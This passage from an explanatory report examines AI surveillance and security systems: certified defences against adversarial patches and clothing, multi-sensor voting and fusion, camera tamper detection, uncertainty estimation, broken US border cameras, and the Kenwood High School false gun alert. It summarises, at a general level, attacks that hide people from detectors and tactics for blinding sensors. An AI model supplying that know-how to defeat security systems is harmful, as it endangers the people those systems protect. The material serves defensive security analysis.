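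The proof also assumes a clean starting image, but a security system can't know whether the frame it has just received is clean. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by using up to four masks at once. Its method can certify an answer even when the image already contains a patch, and did so correctly for 35.1% of images in tests with patches 16 pixels wide. An easier goal is to guarantee a warning instead of the right label. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends that guarantee to images that earlier methods couldn't certify. For a guard, a warning of possible tampering could be nearly as useful as a correct label.

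Certified methods for object detection are less developed. ObjectSeeker masks large parts of the frame in turn and combines the detector's results. Chattopadhyay and colleagues report that its certified robustness was 10 to 40 percentage points higher than that of earlier methods, with a performance drop of about 1% on clean images. In Zheng and colleagues' tests with one patch per image, ObjectSeeker raised YOLOv3's average precision from 32% to 69%, while NutNet, which has no guarantee, reached 87%. When Ma and colleagues put a patch on every person, Faster R-CNN scored 18% with ObjectSeeker and 51% without it. ObjectSeeker's guarantee assumes a single patch, and most of their images had several.

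Adversarial clothing is a bigger obstacle to masking defenses than multiple patches are. Better masks can't solve the problem, because a mask large enough to cover a shirt and trousers also covers nearly all of the person wearing them, leaving the detector little to find in the masked copy.

### What does a defence cost on an ordinary day?

A site runs its defence on every frame, and almost no frames contain an adversarial object. Mistakes on frames without one therefore matter more than they might seem to in a study of attacks.

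Masking can cause missed alerts when ordinary clothes have bold patterns. In the 2025 clothing study, Faster R-CNN scored 88.5% on computer-generated people wearing random patterns that weren't designed to fool a detector, but only 48.5% with SAC switched on. In Li and colleagues' tests, the frame that UDF adds to pictures cut average precision on unattacked photographs from 96% to 69%.

Small objects such as guns are at particular risk of being removed or blurred by these defences, though the studies mostly tested the detection of people. DISPATCH divides a 640-pixel frame into squares 20 pixels wide, so the six-pixel pistol in the car park fits inside one. The diffusion model would fill that square from its surroundings, probably without a gun. The comparison step could then flag the real gun as a suspicious change and remove it. Wavelet masking could also blur a small gun, although the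 detector also examines an unblurred copy of the frame.

If an appearing attack creates a false person or gun in the unblurred copy, the software keeps that box when it merges the results. Masking itself can also create false alerts. In three example pictures from Ma and colleagues' tests of appearing attacks, PAD found all the patches and painted them black, but two detectors then reported the black shapes as objects.

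The value of a defence depends on what share of intruders use adversarial objects. Suppose it raises the detection rate for people in adversarial clothing from 5% to 60%, but lowers it for everyone else from 95% to 94%. The site gains 55 detections for every 100 intruders in such clothing and loses one for every 100 others. Total detections therefore increase only if more than about one intruder in 56 wears adversarial clothing. That might be the case at a military base, but almost certainly not at a school.

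## Do more frames and more sensors make alerts more reliable?

More frames and more sensors usually make alerts more reliable, unless they all fail for the same reason. A second sensor or a later frame can confirm what the first one detected or detect what it missed. The gain depends on how the system combines the results and how often their errors coincide.

### Voting arithmetic

Suppose each sensor at a site detects 90% of intruders and raises a false alert in 5% of one-minute windows, or 72 times a day. Suppose also that their errors are independent, meaning that an error by one sensor doesn't change the chance of an error by another.

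If an alert requires both of two sensors, the probabilities multiply. The detection rate is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, and false alerts occur in 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of windows. If either sensor is enough, the system misses an intruder only when both sensors do, so it detects 99%, but it also passes on both sensors' false alerts. For a rule that requires at least $k$ of $n$ sensors, the detection rate is

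$$D = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j} d^{\,j} (1-d)^{n-j}$$

where $d$ is the detection rate of one sensor. Replacing $d$ with the false-alert rate gives the share of windows with a false alert.

| Rule | Detection rate | Windows with a false alert | False alerts per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 90% | 5% | 72 |
| Both of two | 81% | 0.25% | 4 |
| Either of two | 99% | 9.75% | 140 |
| Two of three | 97.2% | 0.7% | 10 |

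Requiring two of three sensors to alert beats a single sensor on both detection and false alerts. Requiring both of two sensors to alert can do the same if the site also lowers their thresholds. If the thresholds stay the same, the two-sensor rules reduce one kind of error but increase the other. In the bell-curve model used earlier for scores, the single sensor would detect 97% of intruders if the site lowered its threshold until 15% of windows had a false alert. Requiring both of two such sensors to alert would detect 94% of intruders, with false alerts in 2.25% of windows.

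### What if the sensors share a weakness?

Fog can weaken every camera at a site at once. Suppose it is foggy 10% of the time, and each sensor detects 95% of intruders in clear air but only 45% in fog. Each sensor still detects 90% overall. The either-sensor rule now detects 96.75% instead of 99%, so it misses more than three times as many intruders. The two-of-three rule detects 93.6% instead of 97.2%.

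Detection is worse in fog than these averages suggest. In fog, the either-sensor rule detects 70% of intruders and the two-of-three rule detects 43%, slightly fewer than one sensor alone. Majority voting is less accurate than a single sensor when each sensor is wrong more often than right. An intruder who waits for fog faces these lower rates on every attempt.

Thermal cameras don't necessarily solve this. *WiSE-OD* (2025) found that simulated frost and fog also lowered the accuracy of detectors that use infrared images.

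Shared causes also increase false alerts when two sensors must agree. If gusts set off every sensor in 4% of windows, and each sensor has independent false alerts in 1% of the rest, each sensor's false alert rate is still about 5%. But requiring two sensors to agree now leaves about 58 false alerts a day instead of four. A shared power supply similarly reduces detection. If it fails 1% of the time, the either-sensor rule's detection rate drops from 99% to 98%, and adding more sensors on the same supply can't raise it above 99%.

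Sensors that measure different things share fewer weaknesses. *Plan for the Vulnerability Analysis of Deliberate Motion Analytics Algorithm* (Russell, 2025) gives the example of a radar detecting an intruder that a camera can't detect because it is pointed at the sun. For water intakes at nuclear plants, *Detecting Waterborne Threats* (Pickrell, 2025) pairs lidar or a camera, which detects swimmers lying flat on the surface, with sonar, which detects them underwater.

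### What does waiting for more frames filter out?

Temporal confirmation works like a vote among frames from one camera. It removes errors that change quickly, such as errors from a glint or a clump of noise, but does little about errors that last, because a misidentified umbrella held at the same angle looks much the same in every frame.

A standard formula shows how little neighbouring frames can add. If software averages the scores from $n$ frames, and the errors in any two frames have a correlation of $\rho$, the average is as informative as

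$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent frames. With a correlation of 0.8, the 25 frames in one second of video are worth 1.24 independent frames, and even an endless supply would be worth only 1.25. Frames taken further apart are less correlated, so five frames spread over two seconds filter out more errors than five in a row. They also take longer to collect, and a gun that is visible for only one second will fail the test.

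The delay grows when the computer is busy. When Dumitru and Spînu ran all their surveillance models at once, the system processed about 10 of the 30 frames arriving each second. At that speed, a rule requiring five processed frames takes half a second instead of a sixth of a second.

Tracking can recover some of the detections that a strict threshold would lose. In *TriNetra* (Bhise, Ahirrao and colleagues, 2026), the tracker ByteTrack starts a track only from a box scoring at least 0.6. It can then continue the track with boxes scoring as low as 0.1, if they overlap enough with where it predicts the person will be. This helps when someone walks behind a post and the score falls. In 14 short clips, the average track lasted 63% of the clip, compared with 58% when the tracker ignored the low-scoring boxes.

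### The 2026 surveillance study

Dumitru and Spînu's study, published in July 2026, tests some alerts as well as detectors, but the two sets of tests cover different threats. The weapon detector's scores, given earlier, come from still images, and the study has no comparable test of weapon alerts on video. The only weapon result for the complete system comes from one demonstration clip, in which it identified the weapon 3.2 seconds after it appeared, a delay the researchers attribute to temporal confirmation. By comparison, the Antioch student fired ten shots within 17 seconds of entering the cafeteria.

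The best evidence about alerts comes from researchers who ran a fire and smoke detection system on 49 video clips, 24 of which showed fire or smoke.

| Version | Fire or smoke clips with an alert | Harmless clips with a false alert |
|---|---|---|
| Detector alone, any frame | 24 of 24 | 13 of 25 |
| With filters and temporal confirmation | 23 of 24 | 1 of 25 |

That is a large improvement for one extra miss, but the sample is small. One false alert in 25 clips is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 20%. The number of false alerts per day also depends on how much video each clip represents. If each harmless clip represented one minute of ordinary video, a 4% rate would mean about 58 false alerts a day from one camera. The result also doesn't carry over directly to guns, because a fire usually keeps burning in view, while a person may show a gun only for a moment.

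The study also tested alerts for fights and vandalism on 150 clips of real surveillance video. One suspicious two-second window was enough to raise an alert, with no further confirmation required. None of the 50 normal clips triggered one. The published precision figures imply that about 86 of the 100 clips with a fight or vandalism raised an alert of some kind. The missed incidents were mainly distant or very brief.

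Voting across frames can make number-plate reading more accurate, but it can't correct a mistake that recurs in almost every frame. The system took a vote among its readings of each plate, giving more weight to confident ones, and read 27 of 33 plates correctly, compared with 22 when it used the best single frame. It misread the other six in almost every frame, for example by taking a 5 for an S.

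### Early, middle and late fusion

Sensor fusion can combine data at the input, in the network's internal features or at the final predictions (*Aligned Radiometric RGB-Thermal Fusion for UAV Facade Anomaly Screening*, 2026). Visible and thermal cameras are the most common pair.

Early fusion stacks the colour and thermal pictures before detection. A colour picture has three values per pixel, and the thermal picture adds a fourth, so a single detector examines all four. This takes little extra computing, but the pictures must line up. Suppose the cameras are 10 centimetres apart, each with a 90-degree lens and a picture 1,920 pixels wide. If software aligns the pictures for objects 20 metres away, a person 5 metres away appears about 14 pixels out of place. Simply stacking the pictures can also make them interfere with each other.

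Middle fusion gives each camera its own network branch. Each branch turns its picture into features, such as edges and body shapes, and the detector combines these before drawing any boxes. It can learn, for example, to give a warm shape more weight when the visible picture is dark. But it also learns to rely on the branches in combination, so it can detect less reliably when one camera fails.

Late fusion runs a complete detector on each camera and combines the boxes. The voting rules above are a simple form of it, but software can also combine the scores. If a person is as likely to be present as not before the scores are considered, and each score is a true probability based on independent evidence, the odds multiply. Two scores of 0.7 each mean odds of 7 to 3, which multiply to 49 to 9, a probability of about 0.84. If both detectors are responding to the same misleading outline, the second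 score adds no information and the combined probability should stay at 0.7.

Late fusion still works with only one camera because each detector can run without the other. *Modality-Decoupled RGB-Thermal Object Detector via Query Fusion* (2026) describes a detector that keeps much of this independence. It has separate visible and thermal branches and discards poor-quality candidates from a degraded branch before combining the rest.

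### What happens when one camera fails?

A detector that combines images from several cameras can depend almost entirely on one of them without anyone noticing. *On Modality Incomplete Infrared-Visible Object Detection* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2025) tested this on LLVIP, a set of paired surveillance images of pedestrians in poor light. The table gives average precision, averaged over several thresholds for how closely a predicted box must match the true one.

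| Detector | Both cameras | Infrared only | Visible only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFT | 63.6% | 60.4% | 21.8% |
| ICAFusion | 63.4% | 63.4% | 1.0% |
| DAMS-DETR | 69.6% | 69.3% | 15.0% |
| Scarf-Align-DETR (trained for missing images) | 69.6% | 69.3% | 55.5% |

ICAFusion scored the same with or without the visible camera, and close to zero with the visible camera alone. The visible pictures still contained useful information, since the last detector scored 55.5% on them. Yang and colleagues didn't train a visible-only detector, but that score suggests one would have done far better than the three standard fused detectors. If a site's infrared camera failed, a standard fused detector would therefore do worse than a detector that used only the working visible camera. The researchers think infrared pictures were usually enough to find pedestrians, so the detectors learned to neglect the visible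 ones.

Training can largely prevent this. Yang and colleagues split some of the image pairs during training and gave the detector each image separately. On road images, this raised the detector's visible-only score from 18.5% to 37.5% and its infrared-only score from 42.2% to 48.7%, while its score with both cameras stayed at about 50%. The newer detector in *Residual Optimal Transport-Based Experts Collaboration Towards Modality-Aware Infrared-Visible Object Detection* (2026) performed about as well as theirs on LLVIP. On an easier standard that accepts looser boxes, both detectors scored 98.4% with complete pairs and about 96% when every test pair was missing an image.

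Adding a camera that sends bad pictures can make a detector less accurate. Bhise and colleagues simulated a saturated thermal camera, in which much of the picture is at or near its maximum value. Their fused detector's average precision was 14.6% with the thermal features at full strength and 24.9% with the thermal camera switched off, even though the visible-light branch had not been trained on that dataset.

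The comparison exaggerates the harm in one respect, because the researchers had trained the detector with thermal features at about 78% strength. At that setting it scored 28.1%, slightly better than with the thermal camera off. The comparison may also understate the harm, because the visible branch lacked training and a properly trained one might have beaten both.

Their remedy is a reliability score, which the software calculates from properties such as the thermal picture's contrast and sharpness. The detector multiplies the thermal features by this score before adding them to the visible ones. This raised average precision on saturated pictures to 36.8% and left it unchanged at about 70% on clean ones. On blurred thermal pictures, the gain was only 1.5 points because blur barely lowered the score. Using the same score to adjust the tracker gave no benefit.

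Milder faults do less damage. *Alignment-Aware and Reliability-Gated Multimodal Fusion for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) tested the effect of blurring images from one camera at a time and of dimming the visible-light images. The largest drop on any of its four accuracy measures was from 88.0% to 82.7%. *Shifting Focus by Reliability* (2026) found that the loss depends on the type of corruption, so a good result with blurred images is weak evidence that a system will handle saturated or frozen ones.

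### Sandia's perimeter system

Fence systems have combined sensors outdoors for longer. The best-documented one is Deliberate Motion Analytics (DMA), which Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, developed with the company Management Sciences to protect nuclear sites. DMA combines detections from radar, lidar and video software into tracks, and raises an alert when a track shows deliberate movement towards the site.

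*A Novel Architecture for Intrusion Detection Based On "Deliberate Motion Analytics"* (Russell, Stern and Blemel, 2022) explains that DMA keeps several possible explanations for each set of detections, such as a person or blowing grass, and updates their probabilities as more detections arrive. It doesn't use a fixed voting rule, and it postpones a decision when more evidence is likely to come in time. A site can therefore make each sensor very sensitive and rely on DMA to remove the resulting nuisance alarms. In one 15-hour period, DMA reduced many radar alarms to two alerts, both caused by people.

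The table shows results from four trials, mostly as Russell (2023), in *Deliberate Motion Analytics (DMA)*, reports them.

| Trial | Length | Nuisance alarms from the separate sensors | Nuisance alarms from DMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between two fences, 2015 | 6 months | over 150,000 | 1 |
| Desert, outside the fence | 28 hours | 158,599 | 0 |
| Cook nuclear plant, lake shore, 2022 | 61 hours | thousands | 0 from weather and waves, too many from wildlife |
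| Waterford nuclear plant, 2022 | 15 days | thousands | 0 from rain, under 1 a day from birds |

The six-month trial is the most convincing because it lasted long enough to include many kinds of weather. The desert trial is weaker evidence. It recorded no alarms in 28 hours, but the true rate could still be as high as 2.6 a day with 95% confidence, and US nuclear guidance recommends no more than one per zone per day. Russell (2021), in *Performance of DMA Fused Radar and Video*, called it premature to state a rate. A camera tower that probably swayed in the wind also inflated the video count, which makes the reduction look larger.

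In the desert trial, DMA detected all 35 test intruders in each of four groups (walkers, runners, people crawling on their hands and knees, and people crawling on their bellies), which supports a detection rate of at least 92% with 95% confidence. *Security Systems of the Future for SMRs and Microreactors* (Russell, 2026) still presents these results. At Cook, the system didn't meet the requirement for runners because its sensor was too slow. At Waterford, it met the requirement only where the radar had a clear view.

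Russell's 2026 presentation also gives results from 95 drone flights, in which DMA combined each of three radars with a receiver that picks up radio signals. The receiver alone detected 25% of drones and raised no nuisance alarms. The "expected" column shows what the either-sensor rule would give if the two sensors' errors were independent.

| Radar | Detection alone | Expected with receiver | Actual with receiver | Nuisance alarms per day, alone | With receiver |
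|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magos | 23% | 42% | 42% | 60 | 2 |
| EchoGuard | 54% | 66% | 67% | 509 | 4 |
| EchoShield | 80% | 85% | 88% | 33 | 2 |

The actual detection rates are close to the expected ones, which suggests that the radars and the receiver missed drones for mostly different reasons. The fall in nuisance alarms must come from how DMA filters the tracks, because the either-sensor rule would have kept every radar alarm. Fusion didn't make up for a poor sensor, since the system with the Magos radar still missed more than half the drones.

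Sandia helped develop DMA and also ran these tests, mostly with intruders who weren't trying to defeat the algorithm. After seeing the results in 2024, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked for tests with intruders who were trying to defeat it. In a 2025 plan, Russell invites several agencies to try to cross the detection zone unnoticed and expects any weaknesses they find to be classified. In *Topical Report for DMA*, Horowitz (2026) raises the concern that a single act could disable a sensor. Losing the sensor might alert the guards, but they would then have to work out where the attack was coming from.

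### Attacks on both cameras

Redundancy protects less against someone who designs an attack for every sensor at once. The strongest published example is the visible-thermal clothing described earlier, which hid people in most frames from detectors that used both cameras. *CDUPatch* (2025) and *MEC-Patch* (2026) later presented patches meant to work in visible and infrared images together. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) describes an attack that disrupts the match between the two images that fused detectors rely on.

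Assuming that failures are independent also overstates the benefit of a second camera. Suppose clothing fools each of two cameras in 80% of frames. If the failures were independent, at least one camera would detect the wearer in 36% of frames. If both cameras fail in the same frames, for example whenever the wearer faces them, that drops to 20%.

The voting rule determines how many cameras an attacker has to fool. If an alert requires both cameras, an intruder can hide by fooling one. If either camera can raise an alert, the intruder has to fool both, but someone who wants to cause false alerts has to fool only one. If missed intruders are the main concern, each camera should be able to raise an alert on its own, and the site should find another way to handle the extra false alerts.

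Dela Cruz and colleagues suggest that disagreement between visible and thermal cameras, such as a person appearing on only one of them, can also serve as a warning. This won't expose clothing that fools both cameras, and they can also disagree for innocent reasons, such as a warm evening hiding someone from the thermal camera. For a site that expects this kind of attack, radar is a better addition than a third camera, because there is no particular reason to expect a pattern designed to change how a person looks or how warm they appear to change a radar echo.

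## Can a system tell when its sensors are failing?

A system can detect many sensor failures, such as a dead camera or a suddenly covered lens, but it easily misses slow or partial ones. Extra sensors help only while they work, and operators can't tell from the alerts whether they are working, because a failed camera and a quiet scene both produce no alerts.

Even a long period without alerts is weak evidence of a fault. Suppose a working camera leads to one false alert a month on average, at random times. The chance of it producing none is 37% over one month and falls to 5% only after three months. With a better detector that raises one false alert a year on average, reaching 5% would take three years. The site therefore needs separate checks on the sensors.

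### How does health monitoring work?

The simplest check is a heartbeat, a short message that a camera sends every few seconds. If several in a row fail to arrive, software in the control room reports a fault. A heartbeat shows that the camera has power and a network connection, but the camera keeps sending it even if there is paint on the lens or the picture has frozen. Software can usually catch a frozen picture by comparing frames, since noise makes two live frames differ slightly even when nothing moves.

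The software next checks exposure by counting the pixels at the minimum or maximum value, and blur by calculating the average difference between neighbouring pixels, which falls when edges soften. An empty white corridor has few edges even in perfect focus, so the software compares these numbers with a reference taken from the same camera when it was working properly.

*A Survey of Feature Types and Their Contributions for Camera Tampering Detection* (Mantini and Shah, 2023) describes three kinds of tampering: covering a camera, defocusing it and moving it. Each also happens by accident. Dust or leaves can cover a lens, autofocus can fail when a camera switches between day and night modes, and strong wind can turn a camera. A tamper alert is therefore weak evidence of an intruder, although the site has lost the camera's view whatever the cause.

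A camera that has been moved can send a sharp, well-exposed picture of the wrong place. To detect this, software has to check that landmarks, such as the corner of a door, are still in the same positions in the picture.

Partial blockage is harder to grade. *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025), a study of dirty car cameras, notes that people labelling the same obstruction may disagree about how severe it is. For a security camera, the location of the dirt can matter more than the amount, because mud that is harmless over the sky could hide everyone who enters if it covered a doorway.

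A test target checks the detector as well as the camera. Staff can carry a dummy gun past the camera, send a test bag through an X-ray scanner or shake a fence, then confirm that an alert arrives. If a site tests once a week and faults start at random times, a fault lasts three and a half days on average before a test reveals it. A printed figure left in view allows constant testing, but only at one place and distance.

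### The July 2026 lens-occlusion study

The July 2026 study by Ma, Yan and Wu, *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions*, shows how difficult these checks are in practice. Their software measures each frame's average brightness, on a scale from 0 to 255, and its texture, meaning the average difference between neighbouring pixels. It compares both with averages from the last 12 frames it accepted as clean. In the main test, it reported a covered lens if

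- texture fell below 45% of the reference;
- brightness differed from the reference by more than 20 levels but no more than 45;
- brightness was between 60 and 120.

Another check rejected patterns typical of a lighting change. A separate rule reported a sudden scene change only if brightness jumped by more than 80 levels.

The software keeps frames that trigger an alarm out of its reference. When the researchers removed this safeguard, the software soon accepted a covered lens as the normal view and stopped reporting it. The safeguard doesn't help with slow changes. Twelve frames last about half a second at 25 frames a second, so dirt that builds up over a week can enter the reference without ever raising an alarm. Comparing the view with a second reference, saved when the camera was installed, could reveal the buildup.

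The brightness limits also cause the software to miss some blocked lenses. If black tape lowers a dim scene's average brightness from 70 to 5, the change of 65 levels is too large for the first rule and too small for the second. In two real clips, an object close to the lens removed the texture from the image, but the software missed it because the brightness change was outside the accepted range.

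The main test used 400 short sequences made by altering ordinary video, 80 for each of five conditions. The table shows how often the paper's method raised an alarm, compared with a simpler method that measures changes in the distribution of brightness values.

| Condition | Full method | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Lens covered | 94% | 100% |
| Scene replaced | 49% | 100% |
| Camera moved | 4% | 21% |
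| Lighting changed | 10% | 100% |
| Nothing wrong | 4% | 15% |

The simpler method found every covered lens but raised an alarm at every lighting change, which would make it very hard to use outdoors. The full method flagged moved cameras no more often than untouched ones, because turning a camera may hardly change the brightness or texture of the image. In a small separate test, a landmark check found all six moved cameras but raised false alarms on three of six clean clips.

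The researchers then enlarged public test videos to 1,280 by 720 pixels. The software raised no false alarms in 12 sequences without tampering, but it found only six of 18 tampering events. If the five conditions were equally common, six of the 18 were moved cameras, which the method isn't designed to find.

Zero false alarms in 12 sequences doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If the true rate were 26.5%, the chance of seeing none would be

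$$(1-0.265)^{12} \approx 2.5\%$$

The study therefore gives 26.5% as the upper end of its 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably consistent with the result. The interval for the detection rate runs from 13.3% to 59.0%. There would be only a 2.5% chance of the monitor finding six or more of the 18 events if its true rate were 13.3%, and the same chance of it finding six or fewer if the rate were 59.0%. The result could therefore come from a monitor that misses most events or from one that finds more than half.

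The researchers would need 368 sequences without a false alarm to bring the upper limit on the false alarm rate below 1%. They also calculated their intervals as if the sequences were independent, but the sequences came from only eight videos, so the real uncertainty is probably greater. They call the check a "smoke test", a quick trial of whether the software runs properly.

The method did worse on real surveillance video. It found 24 of 576 tampering events that software had added to footage from two cameras, including eight of 192 covered lenses. The researchers also trained a network on footage from one of the cameras. On later footage from that camera, the network identified 89% of tampered frames, with false alarms on 5% of normal ones. On the other camera, it detected no tampering at any threshold that kept false alarms at or below 5%. A tamper monitor may therefore need separate training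 or tuning for each camera.

The strongest evidence about false alarms comes from 9.09 hours of ordinary video, in which the full method raised none. With 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as 7.9 false alarms per camera per day, or 790 a day at a site with 100 cameras. Ma, Yan and Wu add that no public dataset has continuous video of people physically tampering with cameras, so detection rates for real tampering remain uncertain.

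### Can the system measure its own uncertainty?

A camera can pass every health check while the detector performs badly on its images. Three methods estimate how much to trust the detector's answer: confidence calibration, detection of unfamiliar input and conformal prediction.

Calibration adjusts confidence scores to match how often findings are right. One common method converts a score $s$ to the logarithm of its odds, divides by a number $T$ and converts the result back:

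$$s' = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z/T}}, \qquad z = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

Developers choose the $T$ that best fits labelled examples they didn't use in training. If $T$ is 2, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75. Calibration makes the scores better estimates of how often the detector is right, but it keeps the findings in the same order, so the detector gets no better at telling guns from phones.

Calibration depends on the site's input resembling the labelled examples, including in how common guns are. Suppose half the examples showed guns, and findings scored 0.9 were right 90% of the time. At a site where one possible finding in 10,000 is a gun, a finding with that score would have only about a 1 in 1,100 chance of being a gun.

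Detection of unfamiliar input compares each new frame with normal ones. The detector's network turns a frame into a list of numbers, $v$, that describes its contents. Developers calculate the average list $\mu$ for normal frames and a table $\Sigma$ of how the numbers usually vary together, then measure the distance

$$m(v) = \sqrt{(v-\mu)^{\mathsf{T}}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(v-\mu)}$$

This distance is large when a frame differs from the average in ways that normal frames rarely do. The method assumes that frames the detector handles badly are farther from the average than those it handles well. That is plausible for a fogged lens, which changes the whole picture. It is not plausible for a distant pistol six pixels long, because the frame looks almost the same as an empty one. The first snow of winter might also be far from normal but cause no errors. The limit must be set carefully too, because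 if it flags 1% of normal frames and the software checks one frame a second, each camera produces 864 flags a day.

Conformal prediction comes with a mathematical guarantee. Staff stage $n$ appearances of a dummy gun at the site, record the detector's score for each and sort the scores. If they can accept a miss rate of $\alpha$, they set the threshold at the $k$-th lowest score, where

$$k = \lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor$$

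and the brackets mean rounding down. With 199 recordings and a 5% miss rate, $k$ is 10. The next gun's score is equally likely to take any of the 200 positions in the enlarged list. Only the ten lowest positions fall below the threshold, so the chance of a miss is 10 in 200, or 5%.

The guarantee holds for any detector, because a poor one gets a low threshold and many false alerts. However, it requires the next gun to come from the same mix of conditions as the recordings, so that its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among theirs. The guarantee also applies only to the average miss rate. If a tenth of the recordings are from night-time, the detector could miss half the guns at night and none by day, and still meet the 5% limit.

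### Why can a guarantee fail?

New weather breaks the assumption behind the guarantee. In the bell-curve model used earlier, if all scores fall by one unit and the threshold stays the same, the miss rate rises from 5% to 26%. Staff would not learn from the calculation that the 5% figure no longer applies. They could stage more recordings in fog and set a separate threshold for it. For a 5% limit, they would need at least 19 fog recordings and a way to tell when it is foggy enough to switch thresholds.

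Almost every frame at a school is harmless, so software can learn each day how harmless objects score and automatically adjust the threshold to keep false alerts steady. Real guns appear too rarely to show how their scores have changed, so the system could miss more and more of them while false alerts stay on target and the operator sees no sign of trouble.

An opponent can break the guarantee even if the weather doesn't change. The 5% limit is an average, so it doesn't hold for someone who deliberately repeats a way of carrying the gun that the detector misses. An adversarial object creates a kind of input that was never in the recordings. Conformal prediction gives no guarantee for that input, and adding more ordinary recordings wouldn't help.

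### What should happen when the system can't judge?

A system that can abstain gives the operator a third result besides "threat" and "no threat". It can use two thresholds to decide when to abstain. Suppose 95% of guns score above 0.3 and 99% of harmless objects score below 0.6. The system can report "threat" above 0.6, "no threat" below 0.3, and "unable to judge" in between. It should also abstain when a health check fails, whatever the detector's score.

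Abstention can make a weak system look strong. Suppose 100 people carry guns, and the system abstains on 30 of them and detects 66 of the other 70. It has caught 94% of the gun carriers it judged but only 66% of all of them. Unless those 30 people are checked some other way, a site should count them as missed.

The guard on duty needs to know within seconds which area has lost coverage, and the maintenance team needs to know what broke. If the repair takes longer than expected, someone with authority to spend money or close an entrance should hear about it too. If the system only emailed the maintenance team, the guard would keep assuming that no alerts from that area meant nothing was happening there.

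A site has to arrange replacement coverage before a fault occurs. It might send a guard, turn a neighbouring camera, rely on a different type of sensor or lock the door. If each of 100 cameras abstains 1% of the time at random, about one is out at any moment, and one guard could perhaps cover it. A snowstorm that makes 40 cameras abstain at once needs a different plan, such as closing some entrances.

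An opponent can also make a system abstain by using a bright lamp or a spray can. If the site's fallback is to wave people through while the scanner restarts, making the scanner abstain works as well as fooling it, so the fallback should be at least as strict as normal operation. Someone could also blind one camera to draw guards away from another, or do it every evening until staff stop responding. When several sensors fail together, some guards should stay in reserve, since the failures may be the start of an attack.

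### Broken border cameras and the attack from Gaza

Knowing that a sensor has failed doesn't restore its coverage. KYMA's *30% of U.S. border cameras are broken, according to a memo* describes an internal US Border Patrol memo from early October 2024, according to which about 150 of the 500 cameras on surveillance towers along the southern border were out of service. Border Patrol blamed the Federal Aviation Administration, which repairs the cameras, in the memo. Officials also blamed outdated equipment and outstanding repairs, according to The Independent. In response, officials said other layers of security remained in place, Fox News reported.

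Green, Higgins and Bishop (2024), who chaired a US House committee and two of its subcommittees, gave a much higher figure in a letter to the homeland security secretary. Citing unnamed sources, they wrote that more than 66% of cameras in one tower programme were inoperable and that several towers had been out of service for over a year. The two figures may cover different groups of cameras. The chairs also requested the towers' "Daily Availability Reports", which suggests that the agency tracked outages daily and had trouble repairing faults rather than detecting them.

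Money was one likely reason. Reason (2024) quotes a February 2024 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. According to the report, border officials expected funding for the tower programme's operations and support to fall short by 23% that fiscal year and 36% the next, which could leave more towers out of service. Working cameras also need people to watch them, and GAO's *U.S. Customs and Border Protection* (2026) found that the agency had struggled to provide enough staff to monitor surveillance technology on the Canadian border.

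GovTech (2026) reports that a 2025 law directed $6 billion towards towers with AI. *An Explosion of Surveillance Towers is Coming to U.S. Borders* (Gullo, 2026) reports that the number of towers is due to rise from 830 to 2,300 by 2034. Better detectors could miss fewer people, but they can't analyse pictures from a broken camera.

Hamas disabled sensors when it attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. The New York Times reported that month that Hamas used drones against communications stations and surveillance towers along the Gaza border, which stopped duty officers from watching the area by video. The attackers also overran a base where many of the commanders were. A health monitor could have reported the lost towers, but only a working network could have carried the report, and someone would still have had to be able to act on it. A site that expects an armed attack therefore needs a second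 control room, far from the first, that treats the loss of many sensors at once as an alert.

### Was it the sensor or the AI?

Sensor loss and AI failure can look the same afterwards, because in both cases no one responds. O'Donnell and Guo (2026), in *The U.S. spent billions on border surveillance*, describe José Morales Bernal, who crossed into New Mexico in April 2024 within range of three surveillance towers. According to a summary of their investigation in *Media Monitor* (2026), landfill workers spotted him before the Border Patrol did. He was later found dead of exposure 360 feet from the nearest tower.

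The investigation compared nearly 4,000 sites where human remains were found with the locations of nearly 600 towers, and counted more than 1,050 deaths within the towers' advertised range between 2015 and early 2026. Another *Media Monitor* (2026) summary lists broken towers, algorithms that missed people and agents who didn't respond to alerts among the causes. Current and former agents and officials said that algorithms had mistaken groups of people for cattle, and that there were too few agents to answer every alert.

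Anduril, which built the newest towers, replied that the government operates them after delivery and that a nearby incident doesn't prove a tower missed anyone. The second point is fair for any single death, since a tower may have detected the person but nobody responded. We also can't tell from the total number of deaths how many AI errors caused. To distinguish the causes, investigators need the sensor's health log, the recording, the detector's output and the record of who received each alert.

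| What the records show | Type of failure | Example | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No usable picture | Sensor loss | US border cameras in 2024 | Repairs or a backup sensor |
| A working camera pointed elsewhere | Coverage gap | Antioch cafeteria, by Omnilert's account | Moving or adding cameras |
| A visible person but no alert | Detector error | People mistaken for cattle | Better training or a lower threshold |
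| An alert but no response | Response failure | Border agents stretched too thin | More staff or fewer false alerts |

The Border Patrol doesn't formally investigate whether its surveillance should have detected people who died, according to the first *Media Monitor* summary. Without such investigations, the agency can't tell whether additional money would save more lives if spent on repairs, better detectors or more agents.

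## What do human reviewers catch, and what do they miss?

Human reviewers remove most false alerts before the police hear about them. They can also discard a real alert by mistake, and their decision only helps if it reaches everyone who might act on the alert. At Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, armed police came even though reviewers had correctly cancelled a false alert within two minutes.

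### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen and three friends were outside the school after football practice, eating Doritos and waiting for a ride home. At 7:04 p.m. the district's Omnilert software flagged something in Allen's hand as a possible gun. The four students later sued, and Matthews reports that they allege the software put the probability of a gun at 90%. They also allege that Omnilert's reviewers looked at the image and forwarded it.

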